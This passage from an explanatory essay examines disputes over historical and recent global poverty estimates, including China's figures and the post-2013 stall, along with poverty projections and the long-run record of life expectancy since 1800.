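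Wages are a shaky guide to how most people lived. The records come from institutions such as monasteries and colonial trading companies, which may have paid differently from other employers, and most people were farmers rather than urban labourers. Welfare ratios also assume 250 days of work a year, which Sullivan and Hickel call arbitrary. Dividing 250 by the ratio gives the number of days a labourer had to work to reach the poverty line. A Chinese labourer with a ratio of 1.5 could support four people with 167 days of work, but one who found only 140 days could not. The historian John Hatcher argues that labourers worked more regularly in the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Other historians dispute this, but if he is right, yearly incomes improved even where daily wages did not.

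Many labourers also had income from farming, fishing or trade, and women and children worked, which supports the claim that families usually got by. For Ghana, the economic historian Klas Rönnback suggests that such income could raise the ratio by 70 to 90 percent. But neither wages nor GDP reflects the loss of land or grazing rights, so changes in wages may misstate changes in living standards.

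The early data also come from few places. Before 1850, the African wages come from Ghana alone, and the sixteenth-century European heights come from two countries. Researchers have used different baskets of goods to calculate real wages in different regions, which makes wage levels hard to compare. The fifteenth century is also a high starting point for Europe, because labour was scarce and wages were high after the Black Death, and this makes the later decline look larger. Sullivan and Hickel used three indicators to avoid depending on any one, and the agreement among the three is decent evidence that living conditions often worsened before they improved. It is weaker evidence about the cause, and many of the scholars who supplied the data attribute the declines to population pressure. Sullivan and Hickel answer that landowners and governments affected how much food a growing population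 could get, by enclosing land and turning it to commercial uses.

### China before and after the reforms

The choice of method also changes China's poverty trend after 1950. At the $1.90 line, extreme poverty there fell from 66 percent in 1990 to 19 percent in 2005. Sullivan and Hickel cite basic-needs poverty rates from Moatsos's data of 0.2 percent in 1990, 68 percent in 1995 and 24 percent in 2005. On these figures, market reforms caused a sharp rise in poverty, and much of the later fall only reversed it.

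The estimate that 0.2 percent of Chinese people lived in extreme poverty in 1990 is based on official prices, which the state kept low. At those prices nearly everyone could afford the basket of basic goods. Moatsos considers the result unrealistic, because low official prices don't help people if the shops have nothing to sell. He also tried holding non-food prices at their 1995 level throughout, but this raised the estimate to almost 100 percent, which he finds equally unrealistic. His main series uses the average, 42 percent, and he admits that averaging two implausible numbers is "far from resolving the problem".

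Sullivan and Hickel reply that China's socialist system did deliver essential goods, and they point to its exceptional gains in health. Those gains are strong evidence against the scenario where nearly everyone was destitute. They are weaker evidence for the 0.2 percent figure because, as Sullivan and Hickel say of mortality in general, better health care can reduce deaths even while access to food gets worse.

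China had about a fifth of the world's people, so estimates of its poverty rate affect the world figure. ZNetwork's *new data on global poverty* combines basic-needs estimates from Moatsos and Allen and finds that 17 percent of people could not afford basic essentials in 2011, less than 6 points below the 1980 rate. The number of poor people rose from 1.01 to 1.20 billion over the same period. Moatsos's main series has a higher global rate for 1980, between 30 and 40 percent, and China probably accounts for most of the difference. That series has 53 percent of Chinese people in extreme poverty that year, and a Chinese rate near zero would lower the world figure by about 11 points. According to Moatsos, whether the world halved poverty between 1990 and 2015, as the UN's Millennium Development Goals required, also depends on which Chinese prices are used. Poverty in China falls steeply after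 1995 whichever prices he uses.

### Where the two sides agree

In *Capitalism, Global Poverty, and the Case for Democratic Socialism*, Hickel and Sullivan accept that extreme poverty is less common now than at the height of the colonial period. They also accept that nearly everyone before industrialisation was poor by today's standards, because modern medicine and electricity did not exist. Hasell and Roser list exploitative colonialism among the reasons poverty in Asia, Africa and Latin America did not fall earlier, and they agree that the number of extremely poor people kept rising until recent decades.

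The two accounts also agree more about timing than the tone of the argument suggests. In Moatsos's series, extreme poverty between 1820 and 1950 fell from 65 to 61 percent in India and rose from 76 to 84 percent in China. The global decline before 1950 came mostly from elsewhere, above all Europe, where the rate fell from 73 to 21 percent in the west and from 91 to 19 percent in the east. Sullivan and Hickel likewise find no lasting improvement in Asia until the middle of the twentieth century. The accounts differ about Europe. Moatsos estimates that British poverty had already fallen from 80 to 48 percent by 1880, which is when Sullivan and Hickel think improvement began.

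Most of the disagreement is about how poor the world was in 1820, what happened in the three centuries before that, and who deserves credit for the recovery. Sullivan and Hickel credit trade unions, anticolonial movements and public services, but say that confirming this needs more research. The fall in poverty since 1950 is disputed mainly for China before 1995 and for South Asia. Sullivan and Hickel find that Indian wages in the 2000s, measured against the subsistence basket, were still below their peaks of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, even though Indians were living almost twice as long as in 1950.

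The starting level matters most for a forecast. Sullivan and Hickel distrust historical GDP, but even by that measure, output per person fell by 43 percent in China between 1700 and 1820, and by 26 percent in India between 1600 and 1820. Neither country returned to its earlier peak until the 1960s or 1970s. The well-known chart begins after this long decline in the two countries where half of humanity lived, so some of the growth that followed was a one-time recovery.

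## Why did extreme poverty fall so fast, and why has the fall stalled?

Much of the fall in poverty since 1990 could also happen only once. About 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, against 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. The evidence for this period is better than for earlier ones because it comes from household surveys. Most of the poor in 1990 lived in Asian countries whose economies then grew very fast, and those countries now have few extremely poor people. Most of those who are still extremely poor live in countries whose economies have barely grown in recent years, while their populations have grown quickly.

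### Where the poor lived in 1990

China and India had 60 percent of the world's extremely poor people at the start of the 1990s, according to a World Bank estimate that used an older poverty line. More than two-thirds of the people in China and Indonesia were extremely poor then, and fewer than 10 percent are now, Roser writes in his 2025 essay for Our World in Data. The economies of India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines also grew strongly. Poverty fell outside Asia too, in countries as different as Ghana, Bolivia, Mexico and Brazil.

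Between 2000 and 2019, the incomes of most households in East Asia, rich and poor, grew more than 6 percent a year, according to the World Bank. At that pace incomes triple in 19 years. In the model country with a mean income of $3.50 a day and a Gini coefficient of 0.5, tripling every income cuts the poverty rate from 62 to 20 percent. Growth of 1 percent a year over the same period cuts it only to 55 percent.

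The table puts rough numbers on the World Bank's point that progress looks much more modest without China and India.

| | Extremely poor in 1990 | Extremely poor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.3 billion (43%) | 811 million (10%) |
| China | about 1 billion | almost none |
| India | about 0.4 billion | less than 0.1 billion |
| All other countries | about 0.9 billion (28%) | about 0.75 billion (14%) |

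India's figure for 1990 is the two countries' combined 60 percent share minus China's one billion. Because that share comes from an older poverty line, the last two rows are approximate. India's figure for 2026 is based on its 2022–23 poverty rate of 5.3 percent, or about 75 million people.

China accounts for about two-thirds of the fall of 1.5 billion in the number of people in extreme poverty, India for more than a fifth, and the rest of the world for about a tenth. The population of the rest of the world grew from about 3.3 billion to 5.4 billion, so its extreme poverty rate halved even though the number of people in extreme poverty there fell by only about a sixth. The count alone therefore understates progress outside China and India.

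### Why the fall slowed

By Roser's calculation, the number of extremely poor people fell by about 115,000 a day on average between 1990 and 2025. The World Bank's estimates for 2024 and 2026 imply a fall of only about 18,000 a day.

The global decline in poverty can slow even if no country does worse than before. Suppose the world has 100 million poor people. Sixty million live in a country where the number falls by 15 percent a year, and 40 million live in a country where it never changes. After 13 years the total is 47 million. After another 13 years it is 41 million, compared with the 22 million it would have reached if the total had kept falling at the same average rate. The decline slows because few poor people are left in the country that was making progress.

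The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 243 million more people are extremely poor than would have been if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace. The Bank fitted a log-linear trend to those years, in which the poverty rate falls by the same proportion each year, and extended it from 2013. On that path, about 570 million people, or 7 percent of humanity, would be extremely poor in 2026. But the years from 2000 to 2013 include much of China's fall in poverty and part of India's, so the calculation assumes that the countries where the poor now live could have matched that pace. The estimate measures the size of the slowdown well, but it exaggerates how much of it better policy could have prevented.

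Mahler and Wadhwa's estimate of 150 million is smaller, probably because they compare each country with others at the same stage of development. With this method, a country that has finished reducing extreme poverty should not count as having slowed down.

Part of the slowdown is real, though. Between 1980 and 2019, 85 to 95 percent of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the previous decade, according to Mahler, but now fewer than half do. About half of the extremely poor live in eight countries, and of these only India has cut poverty substantially in the last ten years. Poverty fell modestly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania and rose in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. The Bank's 2026 report counts nine countries with more than half of the poor, and the World Socialist Web Site's *World Bank's cure for poverty*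 (2026) lists them as these eight and Uganda.

The pandemic raised extreme poverty in Sub-Saharan Africa by two percentage points, and the rate returned to its earlier level only in 2025, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*. Extreme poverty is still rising in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, which the World Bank treats as one region. Only that region and Sub-Saharan Africa have rates above 5 percent, according to the World Bank.

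The World Bank describes the global extreme poverty rate as unchanged since 2019, but both figures in that comparison are estimates. The Bank treats its 2019 value as a projection because surveys from around that year cover less than half of the people in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Its values for 2025 and 2026 are nowcasts, meaning estimates for years that few surveys cover yet. The rate could have fallen or risen by a few tenths of a percentage point since 2019. The evidence for a stall is still strong, because a fall at the earlier pace would have been several times larger.

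### What holds the remaining countries back

Between 2000 and 2019, the incomes of poorer households in Sub-Saharan Africa grew faster in percentage terms than those of richer ones, according to the World Bank, but overall growth was modest. Unequal growth was therefore not the main obstacle to reducing poverty in those years. From 2019 to 2025, the incomes of the poorest Africans barely grew. Still, inequality seems to matter more than it once did. The share of the world's extremely poor who live in countries with a Gini coefficient above 0.4 has nearly doubled since 2000, to 36 percent, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news summary of the Bank's report.

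The faster a country's population grows, the faster its economy must grow to keep the number of poor people from rising. If the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, it will be 85 percent larger after 25 years. A country where half the people are extremely poor must cut its poverty rate to 27 percent in that time to keep the number of poor people the same. In the lognormal model with a Gini of 0.4, this takes consumption growth of 1.8 percent per person a year. Under the World Bank's 70 percent rule, GDP per person must then grow by 2.6 percent a year, and the whole economy by more than 5 percent. With a Gini of 0.5, GDP per person must grow by 3.4 percent a year.

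War can destroy the assets that people live on. Since 2022, most of the world's extremely poor people have lived in countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict, according to its *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025). These countries had 451 million extremely poor people in 2024, and their poverty rate was five times as high as the rate elsewhere. The Bank projects that they will have nearly 60 percent of the extremely poor by 2030, although they have less than 15 percent of the world's people, according to StratNews Global's *World Bank calls for support to conflict hit economies amid US cuts*.

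Changes to the list of fragile countries exaggerate this pattern, however. More than a billion people live in countries on the list, over twice as many as in 2005, and when a large poor country joins it, all its poor people are added to the total. Only 23 percent of the extremely poor live in chronically fragile countries, while 43 percent live in countries that have moved on and off the list. Much of the poverty in "fragile states" is in places that have had some years of relative stability, which is a little more hopeful than the headline figure.

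Mahler looked at 43 countries that are not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10 percent by 2050. Thirty-three suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption, and seven suffer from all three: Afghanistan, Haiti, Mozambique, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. Debt can keep a government from making long-term investments, and corruption can take the money meant for schools and clinics. These problems plausibly keep countries poor, but we can't tell from the overlap how much each one matters, because poverty also makes wars more likely and governments weaker.

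More schooling and urbanization have not always been enough to reduce poverty quickly. From 2003 to 2013, countries where more people moved to cities and stayed longer in school generally reduced poverty faster, according to the World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty*. But sub-Saharan Africa's poverty rate fell very little, even though its gains in both were comparable to South Asia's. The Bank associates each extra percentage point of urban or educated people with a fall in poverty of about ten points in Asia and about one in Africa. The Asian figure can't be literally right, since China's urban share alone rose by more than ten points in that decade, which would imply a fall in poverty of more than 100 points. The contrast between the regions is still striking, but the researchers stress that these are associations and don't show what causes poverty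 to fall.

Schooling raises incomes only if there is better-paid work to do, and most poor adults already work. The World Bank finds that the employment rate in poor households is only 6 percentage points lower than in other households. But poor workers put in three to four fewer hours a week and support three times as many dependants, Crónica Viva reports. In the Bank's simulations, employing 75 percent of the working-age adults in poor households would cut extreme poverty by a fifth, and paying poor workers as much as comparable non-poor workers would cut it by nearly half. The simulations don't show where better-paid jobs would come from. In the poorest countries, the Bank expects the first gains to come from more productive farms and household businesses, with more women in work.

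### Why Madagascar cannot share its way out

Madagascar's average income is below the poverty line, so redistribution within the country could not bring everyone up to it. Without economic growth, the number of extremely poor people has risen with the population.

The lognormal model shows how income distribution affects the poverty rate in a country with a mean income of $2.50 a day.

| Gini coefficient, with a mean income of $2.50 a day | Share of people below $3.00 a day |
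|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0 (everyone has the same income) | 100% |

In a poor country, a large cut in inequality hardly changes the poverty rate, and a still larger one raises it, because people who were above the line end up below it. Yet someone on $1 a day would be much better off on $2.50, so the poverty rate is a bad guide to whether redistribution helps there. In a richer country redistribution affects the rate much more, as it did in the model when the mean was $7.00.

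Like Madagascar's, the economies of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique, Malawi, Burundi and the Central African Republic have stagnated for decades, and more than half of the people there are extremely poor, according to Our World in Data. Roser still thinks that even very poor countries can do something for their poorest people, and he cites Ravallion's finding that expanded social protection helped today's rich countries to end extreme poverty.

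Redistribution between countries could do far more. The extremely poor fall short of the poverty line by about $1.05 a day on average, so filling the gap for 811 million people would cost about $310 billion a year in PPP dollars, or roughly half a percent of what the world consumes. The true cost would be higher, because this estimate assumes that every dollar reaches the right person and costs nothing to deliver. The United Nations reports that donor governments gave $19.1 billion in grants for poverty reduction in 2024, 8.7 percent less than in 2023. Transfers of the size needed would be affordable, but recent aid budgets give no sign that rich countries are about to make them.

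### What the projections assume

The projections made since late 2025 all show slow progress at best, but they differ on when poverty will start to rise. Much of the difference comes from how each treats economic growth.

| Projection | Assumption about the future | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data, November 2025 | Official growth forecasts to 2030, then each country's average growth of 2015–24 | 831 million in 2025, 793 million in 2030, then rising |
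| United Nations, 2026 | The current trajectory continues | About 9 percent in 2030, down from 10 percent in 2026 |
| World Bank, 2026 | Growth continues at the rates of the past decade | Rate and number both higher in 2030 than in 2026 |
| Mahler, May 2026 | Each country keeps to its current path of poverty reduction | About 15 percent in 2050, over 600 million more people |
| World Bank, October 2026 | Every country matches South Korea's historical pace | 1.2 percent in 2050 |

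Roser used a projection by World Bank researchers, who carried each country's latest survey forward with economic growth and kept inequality fixed, much as the Bank does for recent years. For the years to 2030, they used forecasts published in 2025 by the Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). From then to 2040, they assumed that each economy would grow at its average rate from 2015 to 2024. The projected number of poor people starts to rise when the researchers switch from forecasts to past growth, so the reversal may reflect optimism in the forecasts as much as any change expected around 2030.

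The Bank's 2026 report bases its projection on past growth even for the years before 2030, and it shows poverty rising by the end of the decade. Crónica Viva says this growth is from 2015–24, which includes the pandemic, so a repeat would mean another shock of that size. For its chart of regional poverty, the Bank used growth from 2010 to 2019, which excludes the pandemic. The Bank's figure for 2030 is higher than Roser's 793 million mostly because it assumes poor countries will grow only as fast as they have lately, while Roser's assumes they will grow as fast as official forecasters expect.

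The two also start from different figures. Roser's projection begins with 831 million people in extreme poverty in 2025. After new surveys, above all in South Asia, the Bank now estimates 811 million for 2026. Roser projects a fall of 38 million between 2025 and 2030, and revisions to past data have been more than half that size. A change of this size by 2030, up or down, would be hard to distinguish from data revisions.

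The UN's projected extreme poverty rate of 9 percent for 2030 would mean about 770 million people, close to Roser's figure. The UN projection leaves out the effects of the recent crisis in the Middle East.

Mahler's projection for 2050 extends each country's past pace of poverty reduction instead of deriving poverty from GDP growth. It uses the speed-of-progress method that Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*. A country that has moved at half the typical pace is projected to continue at that pace, and if poverty in a country has been rising, it is projected to keep rising for another quarter of a century.

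That is a severe assumption for countries such as Sudan and Ethiopia, where recent wars did much of the damage, because economies often recover after wars end. But the method extends each country's own recent record, so it also leaves out wars that may start before 2050 in countries now at peace. The 15 percent figure is most useful as a measure of how bad the last decade was in the poorest countries.

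Other forecasts of poverty in 2050 have been much lower. The World Economic Forum's *Eradicating extreme poverty by 2050?* (2023) cites a base forecast of less than 2 percent from the Center for Global Development, an American research group, using the older line of $2.15. The higher line introduced in 2025 accounts for some of the gap, but far from all of it. Forecasts by serious researchers writing three years apart range from below 2 to 15 percent, which is a good reason not to treat any single path as known.

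### Why the outlook may be better than that

Poverty has kept falling at its earlier pace when measured at the higher lines of $4.20 and $8.30 a day, according to Crónica Viva's account of the World Bank's report. In India, for example, the share of people living below $4.20 a day fell from 57.7 percent in the early 2010s to 14.2 percent in 2026, and the World Bank expects it to reach 12.1 percent by 2028 (Dey, 2026, *India's poverty decline among fastest globally, says new World Bank report*). Hundreds of millions of Asians who had already passed the lowest line are still getting richer, and Roser expects the number of people living on less than $5 or $10 a day to keep falling.

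This counts against the claim that material progress as a whole has stopped. But it doesn't help the people below $3.00 a day, since they don't live in the countries where incomes are rising. Many of the gains are also fragile, because most people who have left extreme poverty since 2000 moved only to between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, where a bad harvest or an illness can push them back. About 3.7 billion people still live on less than $8.30, and the share of people below that line has fallen much more than the number.

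A different objection is that African population figures may be too high. Nigeria held its last census in 2006, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has not held one since the 1980s. Nigeria's official figure is about 230 million, but some researchers using satellite images think the real number is 170 to 180 million. Ethiopia's own statistical service estimated 109 million people for 2024, while the World Bank uses 132 million. If Nigeria's population is 50 million below the official figure and 40 percent of Nigerians are extremely poor, the world has 20 million fewer extremely poor people than the Bank estimates.

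That would lower the global count by about 2.5 percent. Similar errors in several countries would lower it further, but they would have to be enormous to explain the stall. A smaller population would not make Nigerian households richer either. The Bank takes the level of household consumption from surveys, which measure it per person directly, and uses GDP per person only to bring the result up to date. Dividing the same GDP by 175 million people instead of 230 million gives an average that is 31 percent higher, but the GDP estimate itself would probably fall too, because statisticians often use population figures to estimate the output of small farms and informal traders.

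Errors in estimates of population growth matter more than errors in estimates of population size. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and the population by 3 percent, GDP per person falls by about 1 percent a year. If the population actually grows by 1.5 percent, GDP per person rises by about half a percent a year. Over 25 years, that difference makes incomes about 45 percent higher. So an economy that looks stagnant may be growing slowly.

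Birth rates may also be falling faster than the UN assumes. In surveys, the average number of children per Nigerian woman fell from 5.8 in 2016 to 4.6 in 2021. Between its 2012 and 2024 editions, the UN already lowered its projection of Nigeria's population in 2100 from 914 million to 477 million.

In the hypothetical world of 8,000 people, the global poverty rate rose from 6.3 to 8.5 percent in 25 years. If the poor country's population grew by 2 percent a year instead of 2.5, the global rate would still rise, to 7.7 percent. Population growth would have to slow to about 1 percent a year to keep the poverty rate from rising. Better population data could therefore make the projected increase smaller, perhaps by a good deal, but only faster income growth would turn it into a large fall.

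Countries have sustained fast growth before. South Korea and Pakistan had roughly the same income per person in 1950, but by 2015 South Korea's had grown 23-fold and Pakistan's threefold, according to *Best ways to fight extreme poverty*, a 2015 column in Arab News. Those figures correspond to growth of about 4.9 and 1.7 percent a year. South Korea achieved this despite a devastating war on its own territory from 1950 to 1953, which is a reason not to assume that conflict keeps a country poor permanently.

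Mahler credits much of the world's progress to spells of this kind, which economists call growth accelerations. A forecaster in 1950 who extrapolated from the previous 250 years of China's economy would have expected more stagnation or decline, and missed the largest fall in poverty in history. The scenario in which every country matches Korea is far-fetched, since few have come close. But poverty has become so concentrated that the global figure no longer depends on many countries succeeding at once. The World Bank expects Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo alone to have a quarter of the world's extremely poor people by 2030. Sustained growth in those two countries would affect global poverty more than anything that happens in the fifty countries with the least poverty.

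## How steady has the rise in life expectancy been?

Madagascar's economy has stagnated for decades, but life expectancy there has risen from below 40 years in 1950 to above 60. Life expectancy might therefore keep rising even where the fall in poverty has stalled. The worldwide rise has been larger and more widespread than the fall in poverty, but it has not been steady. Its pace has changed several times since 1800, and some countries have lost more than a decade of life expectancy within twenty years.

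### The record since 1800

The long series combines two kinds of data. James Riley's *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001* (2005) combines estimates for individual countries and regions into a world average. Few places recorded deaths in 1800, so much of his early figure rests on assumptions about death rates before they began to fall. The United Nations publishes estimates for every country from 1950. Where governments don't register deaths reliably, its demographers use censuses and surveys that ask women how many of their children have died, and estimate adult death rates with statistical models.

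The best data cover far fewer people. Demographers in Germany, the United States and France maintain the Human Mortality Database, which has detailed death rates for about 40 countries, most of them rich. Its Swedish series begins in 1751. Most research on how long people can live uses this database and therefore describes mainly rich countries.

In the table, the figures for 1800 and 1900 are Riley's and the rest are the UN's. The UN figures for 1950, 2019 and 2026 appear in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* and *All countries*, a table from INED, France's demographic institute.

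| Period | World life expectancy at start and end | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 28.5 to 32.0 years | 0.4 years |
| 1900–1950 | 32.0 to 46.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1950–1990 | 46.4 to about 64 years | 4.4 years |
| 1990–2019 | about 64 to 72.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 2019–2026 | 72.6 to 73.8 years (projected) | 1.7 years |

Extrapolating from the nineteenth century would have missed almost all of the later gain, while extrapolating from 1950–90 would have predicted a life expectancy of about 77 years by 2019. The last row includes the pandemic, so it is a poor guide to the underlying pace.

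Much of the gain came from saving children. More than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024, according to Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*. A rough formula shows what this does to the average:

life expectancy ≈ q × 1 + (1 − q) × S

If 43% of children died before age five in 1800, living about one year on average, then a life expectancy of 28.5 years implies that everyone else died at about 49 on average, so adults did not typically die at 28. Today 3.7% of children die before five, and everyone else lives to about 76 on average.

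With today's child death rate and the adult death rates of 1800, life expectancy would be about 47 years. With today's adult death rates and the child death rate of 1800, it would be about 44. The fall in child deaths therefore accounts for between 19 and 30 of the 45 years gained, depending on which change one counts first. Further falls can't add nearly as much, because world life expectancy would rise by less than three years even if no child anywhere died before five.

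### What brought death rates down

Historians still disagree about what caused the early decline in death rates. The British physician Thomas McKeown argued in the 1960s and 1970s that better food was the main cause in England, because deaths from diseases such as tuberculosis fell long before doctors could treat them. His critics replied that towns had also built sewers and cleaned up their water.

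Economists have tried to settle the question for American cities, which began to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller compared death rates before and after each city did so, and credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality in major cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later extended the data, corrected errors in it, and found that none of the measures they studied, including water and sewage treatment, contributed substantially. Most historical questions have much weaker evidence than these dates, so the disagreement is a reason to distrust confident estimates of the share due to sanitation, nutrition or any other cause.

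The effect of vaccines is better documented. Parrou and Kraus report that vaccines have saved an estimated 154 million lives in fifty years. That estimate comes from Shattock and colleagues (2024) in The Lancet, who credit vaccination with 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the period. This figure also comes from a model, because nobody can observe how many children would have died without vaccines.

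In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s, to separate the effect of income from that of other factors. In each period the points lay along a curve, now called the Preston curve, that rose steeply at low incomes and flattened at high ones. The curve also moved upwards from one period to the next, so a country in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than a country with the same income in the 1930s.

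Suppose people live 40 years on average in a country with an income of $1,000, and each doubling of income adds 5 years. Over the next thirty years, the country's income doubles, and the curve relating income to life expectancy shifts up by 10 years at every income. Its people now live 55 years on average. Higher income explains 5 of the 15 years gained, and the shift explains the other 10. By the same reasoning, Preston attributed only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to rising income. He attributed the rest to factors that did not depend on a country's own current income, such as vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and public health programmes.

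That is probably the best single estimate for the period, but growth still matters. The research behind antibiotics needed funding, and most of it was done in rich countries. Income also helps a country use what others discover. In *Wealthier is Healthier*, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (1996) tried to isolate the effect of income by studying changes in growth with causes unrelated to health. They estimated that slow growth in developing countries during the 1980s caused more than half a million additional child deaths in 1990 alone.

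Costa Ricans live slightly longer than Americans on about a third of the income, so a country's position above or below the curve clearly matters too. Rwanda's child mortality fell from 184 to 38 deaths per 1,000 births after 2000, the largest absolute reduction anywhere. Parrou and Kraus credit the country's 58,000 community health workers, four in every village. But Rwanda's economy also grew quickly, and in 2000 the country was still recovering from the 1994 genocide, so the health workers don't account for all of the fall.

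### The straight line of record life expectancy

The best evidence for a steady trend comes from *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel. For each year since 1840, they found the country where women had the highest life expectancy. Swedish women held the record in 1840 with a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000 with almost 85. The record rose by almost three months (0.243 years) per year, and a straight line fitted the points nearly perfectly.

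Record life expectancy had repeatedly passed the limits experts predicted for it. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years, unaware that non-Māori women in New Zealand had already passed 65. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that people aged 50 were unlikely ever to have more than 35 years left on average, but Japanese women passed that figure six years later. Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that if the trend continued, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

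No single country followed this line for 160 years. The record passed from Sweden to Norway, New Zealand, Iceland and Japan as earlier leaders slowed, so the line is steadier than any one country's experience. The early data are also doubtful. When Jacques Vallin and France Meslé (2009) removed the data they considered unreliable, they found several segments with different slopes, the steepest from the 1880s to 1960.

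A regularity in adult death rates helps to explain how a line like this could arise. After about the age of 30, the risk of dying rises by roughly 10 percent with each year of age:

m(x) = a × e^(bx), with b about 0.1

where m(x) is the death rate at age x and a sets its overall level. Reducing the death rate by a proportion p at every age has the same effect as making everyone −ln(1 − p) / b years younger. A cut of 10 percent therefore adds about one year of life. If death rates fall by the same percentage every year, life expectancy rises in a straight line, and a rise of 0.243 years per year requires death rates to fall by about 2.4 percent every year. In the past, saving children added a great deal on top of this, so the line could continue with slower progress among the old. Now it needs that pace at the ages when most people die.

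Women's life expectancy in Japan and Hong Kong has fallen below the straight-line trend in record life expectancy that Oeppen and Vaupel described in 2002. Japan's health ministry reported a life expectancy of 84.6 years for women in 2000 and 87.1 in 2024, a rise of little more than a month per year. On Oeppen and Vaupel's line, the 2024 figure would have been above 90. Women in Hong Kong live about a year longer than women in Japan, still well short of the line.

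### How much the gains are slowing

Olshansky returned to the question in 2024 with *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, which examines the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. He and his colleagues find that gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990. In the last decade they studied, almost every population gained less than two years, short of the three years per decade that they define as radical life extension. Deaths are increasingly concentrated in a narrow range of old ages, so each further year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates. They think that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100 in any country this century, unless medicine can slow ageing itself. They and the optimists really disagree about whether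 such a treatment is possible, which past death rates can't show.

Their results use period life expectancy, whose rise can slow because of a bad decade. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead studied cohorts born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries, using the Human Mortality Database. They used six methods to forecast death rates for the rest of these people's lives, since most are still alive. Four methods, including the UN's projections, forecast death rates for future calendar years and then pick out the rates each cohort will face. The other two forecast each cohort directly.

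In the country with the highest life expectancy, each cohort born between 1900 and 1938 lived 0.46 years longer on average than the one born a year earlier. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Under all six forecasting methods, the gain for later cohorts falls to between 0.22 and 0.29 years, 37 to 52 percent less, and no cohort reaches an average of 100.

Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on cohorts born between 1919 and 1938, whose lives are nearly complete. The worst method underestimated their life expectancy by 2.4 years on average, which is 79 percent of the gap between its new forecasts and the old trend. Bias could therefore explain most of the slowdown this method forecasts. For the best method, the error is 13 percent of the gap.

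The study's stronger evidence doesn't depend on a forecast, because it comes from ages that every cohort has already passed through. In Switzerland, falling death rates under the age of five added 0.24 years of life expectancy per cohort in the earlier period and 0.07 in the later one. That difference accounts for 54 percent of the slowdown, and ages 5 to 20 account for another 16 percent. Even if death rates at later ages fell twice as fast as forecast, Swiss cohorts would gain 0.32 years each, compared with 0.52 before 1939. Restoring the old pace for people already alive would take an extraordinary medical advance. The study doesn't claim that human life has a biological limit, and it covers countries where almost no children die. Life expectancy is 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe, according to INED, so the world average can still rise a long way if poorer countries catch up.

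A separate slowdown began around 2012, when life expectancy almost stopped rising in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Australia, according to *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* (McCartney and Walsh, 2025). Gains among children ran out too gradually to explain such a sudden change. Japan already had the lowest death rates of the countries compared, yet it kept to its earlier trend until 2019. This is good evidence that the other countries had not reached a natural limit.

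McCartney and Walsh blame austerity, the cuts to public services and benefits that many governments made after the financial crisis of 2007–08. They argue that progress slowed for almost all causes of death and all age groups at once, so one shared cause is more likely than many separate ones. In Britain, death rates rose in the most deprived areas. They accept that rising obesity may explain from 10 percent of the stalling among Scottish men to 35 percent among English women. The pattern in poor areas fits their account well, but they go too far in treating the matter as settled. Governments that cut spending most were often responding to weak economies, which can themselves harm health, and some researchers give more weight to the slowing decline in heart disease.

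Lifespans in most rich countries kept becoming more equal even as the rise in life expectancy slowed. Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson (2026), in *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries*, measured how many years of remaining life people lose on average when they die, a figure that falls when fewer people die young. Between 2010 and 2019 it fell by an average of 0.3 years across 20 rich countries, but among American men it rose by 0.4 years, from 12.1, largely because of drug and alcohol deaths.

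### Countries where life expectancy fell

World life expectancy fell by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, according to Statistics Times, mainly because of the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the countryside. This was the largest global reversal since 1950, larger than the one during Covid. Life expectancy recovered within a few years.

Russia's reversal lasted much longer. Male life expectancy was about 65 years in the mid-1960s and then stagnated. It rose to 65 again in 1987 after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales, fell to about 57 by 1994 as the Soviet economy collapsed, and did not return to 65 until around 2013. Heavy drinking, heart disease and violence caused many of the extra deaths. Russian men therefore made no lasting gain in half a century, although Russia had doctors, vaccines and almost universal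 schooling throughout.

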